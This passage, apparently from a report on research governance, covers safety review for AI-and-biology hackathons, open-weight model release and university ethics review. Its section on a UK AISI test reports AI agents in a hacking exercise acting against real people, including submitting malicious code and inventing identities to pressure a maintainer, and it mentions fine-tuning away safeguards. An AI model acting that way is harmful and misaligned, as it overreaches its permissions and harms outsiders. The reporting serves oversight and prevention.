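Registration is the organiser's best chance to set terms, because applicants still want a place. BlueDot required the host's approval for places in London, and an organiser could use that approval to turn away people who won't accept the rules. Applicants should give their real names and a phone number. They should agree to avoid the work on the barred list, publish nothing until a reviewer clears it, report any incident the same day, and stop if the organiser asks them to.

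The list should fit on one slide. A three-tier project list is too long for a weekend, but its strictest tier is short enough to use alone, with two added rules. Teams may not help an order get past DNA screening, and they may not act on systems, accounts or people outside the event without consent.

For the idea check, each team answers four questions in one sentence each. What will the finished system do? Which data, models and tools will it use? What will it connect to? What is the worst thing a stranger could do with it? The reviewer replies "start", "start with this change" or "talk to us first". One person makes the final decision, since experts often disagree and a team can't wait for them to agree.

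A reviewer's most useful answer will often be "Start with this change." Before AIxBio, a developer of DNA screening software at IBBIS published *Ideas for AI x bio hackathon projects*, which warns that a team could spend the weekend building a system to disguise dangerous sequences and create more risk than it reduced. The developer suggested narrower projects, such as automating one step of customer identity checks, and asked anyone who found a way to disguise sequences to tell screening specialists before the public.

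The same developer was on holiday that weekend and offered to talk to teams another time, which is a good reason to draw up a rota. AIxBio's San Francisco site was open from 10:00 to 20:00. If the Berlin site kept the same local hours, at least one site would have been open for 19 hours out of every 24. An adviser doesn't have to be a specialist in every field but should be able to pause a project and know who to call. Teams also change plans on Saturday night, when their first idea has failed. If any of their four answers changes, they should send the new answer to the adviser before continuing.

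Demonstrations need their own check because the audience can record them on their phones, which makes showing a project to a full room close to publishing it. BlueDot scheduled its demonstrations for Sunday afternoon. Reviewers can limit a worrying project's demonstration to the judges. Over the following two weeks, they can approve the whole entry for release, or approve the write-up and hold back the code.

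The entry template could help with that last review. *The Three Laws of AI Biosafety* (Soltani, 2026), an AIxBio entry that scores how well eight biological tools are governed, has a section on limitations and a statement on the use of language models, but no section on how someone might misuse the work. That hardly matters for a project like Soltani's, but a compulsory section on misuse would take most teams five minutes, and the reviewer could look more closely at entries where it was blank or careless.

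### What AI agents did in a British government test

The ban on acting outside the event matters most for AI agents, which can act on the internet faster than a team can read what they are doing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned this in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise for agents on simulated networks, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

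Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, compared with 8% overall. However, the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages that later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and no agent broke out of its test environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within its limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. The actions began on Saturday 25 July, and a general security alert revealed them on Tuesday 28 July. AISI stopped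 everything within an hour of the alert, but a hackathon that started that Saturday would already have ended.

A student team using a commercial model will normally have its filters on, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. But the other conditions are common at hackathons, where teams have an open internet connection, a hard task, hastily written instructions, and nobody reading the log. A team running an open-weight model may also have no filters.

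The easiest fix would be to instruct the agent to leave outsiders alone, but blocking the connection is safer because the agent may not follow the instruction. AISI now advises evaluators not to rely on a model to stay within its limits on its own.

### A rule for networks and real targets

A workable rule could read:

> An agent may connect only to addresses the reviewers have approved for its team. It may not contact, log in to, test or change anything belonging to someone outside the event unless the owner has agreed in writing.

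Most teams will need only the model provider's address and a test server. Students can still browse the web themselves and save pages for the agent to read. An agent that sends email can write to invented people on a mail server that delivers nothing outside the event, so a wrong address like the one in Ana's case would do no harm. Security projects should attack practice machines with no route to the internet. Some companies publicly invite strangers to look for flaws in their systems. Such an invitation can count as written agreement, but a reviewer should read the terms first because they may exclude automated tools.

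The rule is hard to enforce if every agent runs on a student's laptop. BenchSci (2026) had teams at a two-day hackathon in February run their projects in a temporary Google Cloud environment with a spending cap, using only public data. An organiser who supplies something similar can block unapproved addresses, watch for attempts to reach them, and shut everything down on Sunday night. Online participants could still run an agent at home, so the organiser might give prizes only to projects that ran in the supplied environment. This should be enough for the far more common student who would otherwise leave the connection open by default, though it won't stop someone determined to ignore the rule.

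Organisers who set a technical challenge should also solve it themselves beforehand. AISI is now adding checks that its exercises can be solved by the intended route, and it requires staff to justify internet access.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose that 60 teams enter, a reviewer spends ten minutes on each idea, and 15% of the teams need a further 45-minute review. Four reviewers start at 08:00 on Saturday, finish the short checks first and take no breaks. These figures are invented.

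| | 60 teams | 120 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Short checks | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| Teams that need a full review | 9 | 18 |
| Full reviews | 6 h 45 min | 13 h 30 min |
| Total reviewer time | 16 h 45 min | 33 h 30 min |
| Last short check ends | 10:30 | 13:00 |
| Last full review ends | 12:45 | 16:45 |

The plan is tight but possible with 60 teams, but with 120, half are still waiting for a first answer at 10:30. They have come to build something and will start without permission, so the rule that nobody builds before the check will fail first. Reviewers will then probably begin to skim. Cutting a ten-minute check to four minutes would get them back on schedule, and the records would not show that anything had gone wrong.

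Organisers who plan Saturday's reviews around the number of entries submitted last year could face far more teams than expected, even without a sudden rise in popularity, because many teams that start never submit anything. Kosonocky expected 60 teams at Bits to Binders and received designs from 28. That contest lasted about six weeks, so the dropout rate at a weekend event may be lower.

Eight reviewers could check 120 teams by 10:30. If the organiser can't find eight, it is better to close registration early or offer ideas that reviewers have already approved. If 60 teams used a pre-approved idea unchanged, four reviewers could keep nearly to the original timetable.

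AIxBio suggests that organizers can find enough experts. It had more than 40 reviewers, who wrote over 220 reviews of the finished projects. At the rates in the example, checking 85 ideas would take about 24 hours of work in total, or 36 minutes each for 40 reviewers. The difficult part is getting them to do it on Saturday morning. The check before publication might take just as long, but reviewers can spread it over two weeks.

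### Prizes, publication and the following Monday

Prizes can undo much of this work. AIxBio's judges scored novelty, impact, rigour and clarity, and a frightening demonstration can score well on novelty and impact. OBSERV's judges would have scored how badly society would suffer if someone exploited a weakness, with only bonus points for suggesting a fix. That suits a closed contest for finding weaknesses, but at an open event it would reward teams for producing what reviewers have to hold back. Judges at an open event should give most of the points for a defence and the evidence that it works. A team should also be able to win with an entry that only the judges have seen, or it will have a reason to hide the risks from the reviewers.

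Submission systems can publish an entry before anyone reviews it. Microsoft's *Hack Submission* (2025) told teams at an AI agent hackathon to file their projects in the issue tracker of the event's code repository. If such a repository is public, anyone can read an entry as soon as the team files it. Standard terms can also cause trouble. The terms for one OpenAI hackathon give the company a permanent and irrevocable right to display and distribute entries. An organiser who borrows such wording should add that entries stay private until someone has reviewed them. Organisers can also submit a dummy entry before the event to check what a stranger can see.

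Promising projects continue after the hackathon ends. Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application* gives invited teams about two weeks to turn a hackathon entry into a polished blog post. According to Apart Research, AIxBio's winning team in Berlin got three months of round-the-clock access to a workspace and laboratory. A software project that moves into a laboratory needs a new review.

Student organisers may have moved on by the time test results arrive. The last results for Bits to Binders came in August 2025, a year after the contest opened. Kosonocky and two other organisers had spent that summer on internships in another city, and earlier in the year they had found nobody to take over the student society. Nothing alarming seems to have come of this, but a worrying result could have reached people who had neither the time nor the authority to deal with it.

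The owner should therefore work for the host or another lasting organisation, and the event's reporting address should belong to that organisation rather than a student. In the first week, the owner closes the accounts and passes any security flaws to the people who can fix them. For the next six months, teams tell the owner if they want to add a risky feature, move into a laboratory or publish something the reviewers held back. Releasing a model's weights should always require a new decision, even if the reviewers cleared the demonstration, because nobody can recall the copies.

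## Releasing open-weight models without a safety department

A hackathon organiser can hold back a team's weights until someone has reviewed them, but most small groups that release models have no organiser. They have only an account on a sharing site and perhaps a busy supervisor. They can still fix or abandon the model until they upload it.

### Why release is the step that counts

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and went back to an earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month. If a similar fault appeared in that model, OpenAI could stop distributing it but could not change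 or delete the copies other people already had.

Users can also switch off any filter on a downloaded copy, or fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) until it stops refusing requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They write that users can undo any safeguard with enough data and training, so a developer can only make removing one more laborious.

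Biological design tools have fewer safeguards to remove. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. A user enters a string of letters that stand for amino acids, and it looks the same whatever the user plans to do with the result. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on choosing the training data and controlling who gets the model.

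iGEM deals with irreversible release by banning it. Teams may not let an engineered organism out of the laboratory, but they can publish its DNA sequence and still win a medal, so the ban costs them little. A similar ban would cost an AI group much more, because other researchers cite and build on models they can download, and many journals require authors to share them. It would also be excessive, since most small models are harmless. AI groups can still treat building and release as separate permissions, as a hackathon should.

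### What developers do now

Few developers of biological models report any safeguards. The research group Epoch AI checked more than 360 of these models for data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage* (2025), report that fewer than 3%, or about ten models, had any of these. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards. Many of these tools make predictions that would be hard to misuse, so the low figure is not alarming in itself.

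RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concentrated on the most advanced tools. They found 1,131 tools and chose 57 for detailed assessment (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they should be followed up case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

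According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 61.5% of the high-concern tools (8 of 13) were fully open source. The assessors scored tools partly on accessibility and partly on capabilities, so open-source tools were more likely to be rated high-concern. Still, developers have already released several of the most worrying tools in full.

Large companies' model documentation gives small groups few safety practices to copy. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten organisations, as of October 2025. Six of the ten mentioned choosing training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing what happened when someone retrained its model to cause harm. None mentioned staged release or training designed to resist tampering. The companies may have done more than they documented.

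Ordinary uploads have even less documentation. A *model card* is a page that describes what a model does, how its developers trained it and where it fails. Researchers led by Weixin Liang at Stanford analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, using data from October 2022. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but the models with cards accounted for about 90% of downloads. Fewer than one card in five had a section on limitations. The site has grown a great deal since then, so these shares may have changed.

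Some academic developers have done better with modest resources. *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI)* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a University of Wisconsin–Madison team that built a model for studying viruses. Before releasing it, the team calculated what share of the viruses in its training data infect humans and other mammals, counted how many sequences were on official watchlists, and asked independent experts about the likely effects. A small group could take the same steps without a safety department.

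### Three attempts at community rules

Protein designers have written the most detailed promises. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety, which led to the *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) had 154 signatories a week after publication and 186 by April 2025, including the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker. Most signatories lead research teams.

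The signatories made ten commitments, including promises to evaluate their software, limit the release of systems with serious risks they could not resolve, report concerning research, and buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The last two resemble the duty to report and the boycott that the Berkeley conference backed away from in 2006, though by 2024 most large suppliers were screening anyway.

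The statement sets no penalty for breaking a commitment. Signatories carry out the commitments "in ways that are appropriate for them", and UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* explains that a signature does not imply endorsement by the signatory's institution. An obvious breach might embarrass a well-known scientist, but it would be hard to prove that a release was careless, because each signatory decides which risks are "meaningful".

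About 40 people met in Washington in January 2025 to work on putting the commitments into practice, and others also took part (Rosetta Commons, 2025). *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), published in June, contains the resulting recommendations. Samuel Curtis, who co-hosted the meeting, helped write a biosecurity module for protein design courses at Johns Hopkins University.

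There is less evidence that the commitments changed how developers test models. In late 2024 Curtis and colleagues surveyed members of Rosetta Commons, a consortium of protein design laboratories, and got about 54 responses. Some respondents had checked individual proteins for problems such as toxicity, but none gave an example of assessing a whole model. This is weak evidence, since many of the respondents may have been users rather than developers.

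Curtis and colleagues also knew of four teams that had assessed their own models. As far as they could tell, no team had assessed a model's risks before training it or decided in advance what result would require action. Without such a threshold, a team that wants to publish can find a reason to accept almost any result.

BigScience, a volunteer research project that Hugging Face coordinated, tried to restrict harmful uses of its model through a legal contract. In 2021 and 2022, more than 1,000 researchers worked on BLOOM, a large multilingual language model trained on a French public supercomputer. They wrote an ethical charter of shared values such as openness and responsibility, and a licence that turned some of their concerns into binding terms. Anyone could download BLOOM, but the licence prohibited more than a dozen uses, such as harassing people, spreading falsehoods to harm others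 and giving medical advice. Anyone who shared a modified version had to pass on the same restrictions.

Someone who broke the licence could lose the right to use BLOOM and face a legal claim, but somebody would first have to discover the misuse on a private computer and then pay a lawyer. The licence also reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but BigScience had no practical way to restrict the use of a downloaded copy.

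A licence like this probably works best on companies, whose lawyers read it, and on people who would have behaved well anyway. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, adopted similar terms in 2022, but Casper and colleagues include early versions of it among the models people commonly use for deepfakes.

There was no agreed rule when the third case began. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan. Kilcher had retrained an open language model on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. Bots running the model then posted on the board tens of thousands of times, by Kilcher's count, without disclosing that they were bots.

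Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher, objected that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment. Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning it. Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times. Kilcher called the project a prank and asked critics for evidence that it had harmed anyone.

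Kilcher lost the model's page on Hugging Face and the respect of some colleagues, but kept the YouTube channel and the audience the stunt had attracted. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would probably have tried to discourage the experiment if Kilcher had asked. Anyone with an account could upload a model, so Kilcher did not need to ask.

Hugging Face could not investigate every upload before publishing it, and Casper and colleagues write that sharing sites still struggle to find models that break their policies. But a small group can check its own uploads by publishing only through a shared account, with upload rights limited to the supervisor and one other person who did not build the model. A student could still use a personal account, but would have to break a clear rule to do so.

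### Four ways to release a model

| Option | Main cost to the group | What it can still control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Almost nothing | Nothing about existing copies |
| Leaving out hazardous data | Filtering work, and perhaps some useful ability | What the model learned, but not what others teach it |
| Staged release | A delay, and somewhere to run the model | Everything until the last stage |
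| Managed access | Staff time and hosting for as long as people use the model | Who gets access and, if the group hosts the model, how they use it |

*Full release* suits most small models. The group should still write a model card and give a contact address that will work after the students leave.

Developers have to remove hazardous data before training. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data for Evo, its genome model. EvolutionaryScale, a biotechnology company, left virus and toxin data out of the open version of its protein model, ESM3, and then compared its performance with that of the unfiltered version.

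Casper and colleagues describe a method of filtering language models' training data that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics. Someone who has the removed data can partly undo the filtering by retraining the model on it. A student group that starts from another developer's model inherits that developer's choice of data.

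*Staged release* gives a group time to learn from a few users before it gives up control of the model. Ten named testers could try a hosted version for two weeks and report anything unexpected. More technical methods exist, such as encrypting the model so that users can run it only with the developer's help, but Casper and colleagues say that existing systems can handle only fairly small models. Testing is of little use unless the group has already decided which results would make it stop the release.

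*Managed access* means giving a tool only to users who meet stated conditions, with stricter conditions for riskier tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, proposes four tiers. Managing access is easier when the developer hosts the model and users send it requests over the internet, because the developer can watch for unusual activity.

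| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad protein or genome model that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy to avoid existing immunity | The same users, if they have a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
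| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments | The same users, if they have a specific project that needs it | The same users, if they have a reason |

At level 2, the developer checks the user's affiliation and either an email address or a phone number. Level 3 adds a video call or an identity document, and some sign that the user belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, the developer also verifies the project, for example by looking at grant documents or contacting one of the user's colleagues. DNA suppliers already make similar checks on their customers.

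These checks favour people at well-known universities, so Carter and Butchello suggest also accepting membership of a relevant group, or a reasonable explanation, in place of a university email address. This would help community laboratories and researchers in poorer countries, but assessing these alternatives takes more judgement than an automatic email check. Some scientists may also be reluctant to identify themselves because they fear that interest in a sensitive subject could cost them funding.

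The hardest part for a student group is keeping the system going. The developers Carter and Butchello interviewed mentioned hosting bills, legal fees and the time needed to check each user. A group whose members graduate every year would have trouble even with level 2. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms that could do this work. Until one is available, a university laboratory can put a request form on a sharing site and make a permanent member of staff responsible for it.

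Restricted access can fail at wealthy companies too. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to vetted cybersecurity partners. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) notes reports of unauthorised access within days.

### The argument for openness

Many scientists think that restricting models does more harm than good. Curtis and colleagues argue this about protein design models, starting with reproducibility. Other researchers cannot properly check a result if they cannot run the model. Some advances have also come from people who took a published model apart and used it for something its developers had not planned, which is not possible through a website that only returns answers.

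The second argument is equal access. A small academic group may not be able to run an access system, so a rule requiring one could make its model unavailable to everybody. Openness also helps defenders, because people who build DNA screening software can use the latest design tools to improve it. Casper and colleagues credit the open release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

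The third argument is that a new tool often adds little risk. Curtis and colleagues want evaluators to ask what the tool makes possible or noticeably easier. They also note that a designed protein can do harm only after someone has made it.

Most respondents to Curtis and colleagues' survey did not find developers' safety reasons for restricting protein design tools credible, and some suspected commercial motives. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in 2024 without its code or weights. After scientists protested, an employee announced that the weights would follow within six months. The reversal does not prove that the safety concern was insincere, but a developer who restricts a model should explain the risk and say what would change the decision.

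Supporters of managed access can answer much of this. Carter and Butchello would accept peer review and reproduction as legitimate reasons for full access wherever possible. They also distinguish open models from accessible ones, because a biologist who cannot set up the software may get more from a simple hosted version than from a free download. Defenders can also get access without a public release. Microsoft and IBBIS, for example, used tiered access to share sensitive data and tools from a study of weaknesses in DNA screening.

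The argument about added risk is the strongest, but its conclusion can change after a release. In 2024, Curtis and colleagues thought language models were unlikely to help a knowledgeable attacker much, partly because GPT-4 had mostly repeated existing tutorials when researchers asked it to plan a protein design. By spring 2026, Teran reported that coding agents had made biological software easier to use and could help build new tools. A model that was safe to release because few people could operate it may not remain safe.

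If each group compares its model only with what is already public, ten releases that each add a little capability can together add a lot. A group should therefore also consider whether its model would complete a task that existing tools can only partly do.

Openness is still the right default for most small models. Even among the 57 advanced tools in the RAND assessment, about half needed no immediate action. But a tool in NTI's highest tier could contribute to a pandemic, and keeping some control over it is worth the inconvenience of a request form.

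### Which laws reach a small release

The new laws on AI developers mostly apply to companies that train very large models. In the European Union, duties for providers of general-purpose models have been in force since August 2025 (*BioTIER*, 2026). The European Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, so a specialised protein model would not usually qualify.

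Providers of openly licensed general-purpose models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, which few student groups could afford.

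California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also targets large developers. Smaller groups still have to obey privacy, copyright and criminal law.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Curtis and colleagues had argued that computing power was a poor measure of risk in biology, where one of the best tools for a sensitive prediction task takes minutes to train on a laptop. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* raises the same doubt. A small biological tool can therefore be among the riskier ones and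 still fall outside every law that uses a computing threshold.

### One student group decides

Suppose six students have retrained an open protein model with 650 million parameters to suggest more heat-stable versions of an industrial enzyme. They used 40,000 public sequences from the enzyme's family and 600 new stability measurements from their university's laboratory. They want to publish the weights, code and data before a conference in three weeks. All the figures in this example are invented.

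The students first check whether the computing thresholds apply. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of units the model reads in training, which here are amino acids. If the average sequence has 300 amino acids and the model reads the whole set ten times, it reads 120 million of them:

6 × 650 million × 120 million ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The European threshold of 10²³ is about 200,000 times higher, so the students will have to judge the risk themselves.

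The students need to know what the retraining added, since the original model is already public. Carter and Butchello's list of possible misuses includes making harmful proteins more stable, so an ability that works on many kinds of protein would matter more than one that works only on this enzyme. To check, the students can show the original and retrained models 1,000 pairs of protein variants with known stability and count how often each model picks the more stable one. The variants should come from harmless proteins in unrelated families, not from toxins.

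Before running the test, they write down a rule that if the retrained model beats the original by more than five percentage points on the unrelated proteins, they will ask an outside expert before releasing anything. With 1,000 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

| Correct choices (guessing would give 50%) | Original model | Retrained model, result A | Retrained model, result B |
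|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme family | 55% | 71% | 71% |
| Unrelated harmless proteins | 54% | 55% | 68% |

With result A, the new ability hardly extends beyond the enzyme family. The new measurements are a risk factor in NTI's framework, but 600 measurements of an industrial enzyme are unlikely to help anyone cause harm. The students can treat the model as level 1 and release everything. They should describe both tests in the model card and state that nobody has checked the suggestions in a laboratory.

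With result B, the students have made a more general tool, so they should treat it as at least level 2 and ask an expert whether it belongs higher. Carter and Butchello explain that publishing the code and data but withholding the weights works only if retraining the model would take more computing power than most people can get. Here, anyone with a good graphics card could probably retrain it overnight, so the students would also have to withhold the 600 measurements, or at least find out how well the model performs without them.

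At level 2, the students could offer a hosted version to anyone and the full model on request. If 200 people ask for the full model and each check takes five minutes, somebody will spend about 17 hours on the checks, much of it after the students have graduated. Before the group announces the model, the supervisor should agree to do that work. If the supervisor can't, the students could publish the paper and a hosted demonstration, and delay the full release until they find someone who can.

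If the expert does not reply within three weeks, the students should present their results at the conference and release the model later. They may lose some attention, but they can end the delay whenever they like. RAND is planning an online calculator that would give developers a rough risk assessment, though RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate. Whatever the students decide, they should record the test results, their reasons and the name of the person who approved the release, so that next year's group knows why one model is public and another is not.

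## Setting up review in academic AI labs

Compared with a volunteer model project, a university AI lab has the advantage of an employer, a permanent supervisor and usually an institutional review board (IRB) on campus. But most AI research has no human subjects for an IRB to protect, and American boards are not free to consider wider harms instead. Under the federal rule quoted in Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, a board weighing risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained". A university may set up another body to consider those effects, but few have.

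Boards can struggle even when a computing study affects people directly, as two cases from Minnesota and Zurich show.

### Flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the developers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student, and Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor, wanted to find out whether someone could hide a vulnerability in a fix that looked useful.

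The university's IRB apparently decided that this was not research on human subjects, according to *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021), a post on the forum MetaFilter. That decision is defensible if the study's subject was a procedure for checking code. But the researchers could test the procedure only by deceiving the people who carried it out and taking up their working time.

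The paper also passed peer review at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading computer security conference. *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper* (Corbet, 2021) reports that the four reviewers' scores put it in the top 5% of submissions.

The real penalty came from the kernel developers in April 2021, when Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees stable releases of the kernel, banned the whole university from contributing. The immediate cause was a faulty patch from another Minnesota developer's experimental bug-finding tool, as destinyland recounts in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Kernel developers wrongly suspected that the earlier experiment was still going on, so the ban also affected people at Minnesota who had nothing to do with the study.

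None of the deliberately flawed code reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, but kernel developers still had to go back through Wu and Lu's earlier contributions to check. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper and apologised for not finding a way to consult the community first. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) calls the project "inappropriately designed". Wu and Lu could have asked a few senior kernel developers for permission without telling the other reviewers about the test, as companies often do when they hire someone to test their security.

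### AI comments on Reddit

The Zurich researchers wanted to know whether a language model could change people's minds. Over four months, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. Nobody on the forum knew about the experiment. According to The Decoder, the researchers nevertheless told the model that the users had given informed consent.

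Unlike the Minnesota board, the ethics committee at the University of Zurich considered the study within its remit. It warned the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. The researchers did not follow the recommendations, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025).

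After the forum's moderators made the experiment public, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but stood by its approval of the study. Reddit went further by banning the accounts and preparing legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish their results, so they lost most of the benefit of four months' work.

Zurich's committee needed the power to delay the study until the researchers had responded to its advice, and Minnesota's board needed the authority to review a wider range of research. In both cases, the people with real power were outsiders who found out too late to prevent the experiment. These were relatively easy cases because someone could see what had happened and complain. A lab that trains a model to predict which chemicals are toxic has no online community to warn it about misuse.

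### What American dual-use policy covers

Biologists also face government review of dual-use research, but it mostly doesn't cover AI models that design proteins or genomes. A new American policy on dual-use research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

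Like the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA, the new policy works through research funding. The United States Government (2026) will no longer pay for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society. If a project might come close to this, a university panel of at least five people assesses it with the lead researcher. A single national body then reviews it before the funding agency makes its decision. If a funded project moves into prohibited work, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

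The policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concerns. This exemption covers software and computer designs for new biological agents. Review begins when a proposal includes plans to make something dangerous that the computer designed. A lab could therefore publish a powerful design model without federal approval, but a biologist might need two reviews to test one of its more worrying designs.

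Some computational labs may still have to do paperwork despite the exemption. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must check all their life sciences research against the policy's definitions, and the policy counts bioinformatics as a life science. A group working on protein models may therefore have to state in writing that its work is not dangerous gain-of-function research. Guidance from funding agencies could settle this, but one section of the policy gives them 120 days to issue it and another gives them 180. In the meantime, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps on hold any laboratory projects that might fall under the ban.

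The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) suggested that Congress extend dual-use oversight to computational research. The government instead chose to monitor the field through a group of agencies that the White House science office will convene. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (November 2026), the new DNA screening policy also places its duties on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools. None of these policies is aimed at labs whose models write code or hold conversations, so a university that wants that work reviewed has to arrange the review itself.

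### Stanford makes the grant wait

In 2020, Stanford University started its Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which covers harms to society that an IRB leaves out. The university's AI institute does not release a grant until the review is complete. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year.

Researchers attach a statement of at least one page to their grant application, describing the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and how the design will reduce them. The institute selects the proposals it wants to fund on scientific merit and sends only those to the panel. Two faculty members read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one with a different background. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the proposals that raise the most concern. All applicants get written comments,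 and some must reply before they receive funding. The panel's exchange with researchers takes one to two weeks.

In that year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 small ones (39% of the total), and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the small proposals, reviewers raised at least one risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

The researchers liked the review more than one might expect. Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their project's design. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. All of them said they would go through the review again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed the first time would do so only if they had to.

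The interviews gave more modest results. Of 16 people from 15 projects, four could name something specific they had changed. One engineering team, working on sensors in buildings, was thinking of rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six others were too early in their projects to say. One researcher thought the panel's comments might have changed the project, but the team had already collected the data that the comments were about.

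This evidence is encouraging, but it can't show how much the review reduced harm. There was no comparison group, and some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Some of the promises were also weak. A team developing workplace stress detection agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper, which would not stop an employer from using a later product to monitor staff.

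By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, and deliberate misuse had come up as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects, according to Stanford HAI (2024). One team planned to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, a project that an IRB would probably never have seen. The examples on the ESR's form helped the researchers see that someone could use the tool to find poisons. They promised to monitor its use, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The team consulted officials, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to the ESR, which started work on a framework to address the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

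Few funders ask about potential harm. Prunkl and colleagues' *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that application forms tend to ask about public benefit, so applicants have little reason to bring up harm.

### Impact statements and ethics flags at conferences

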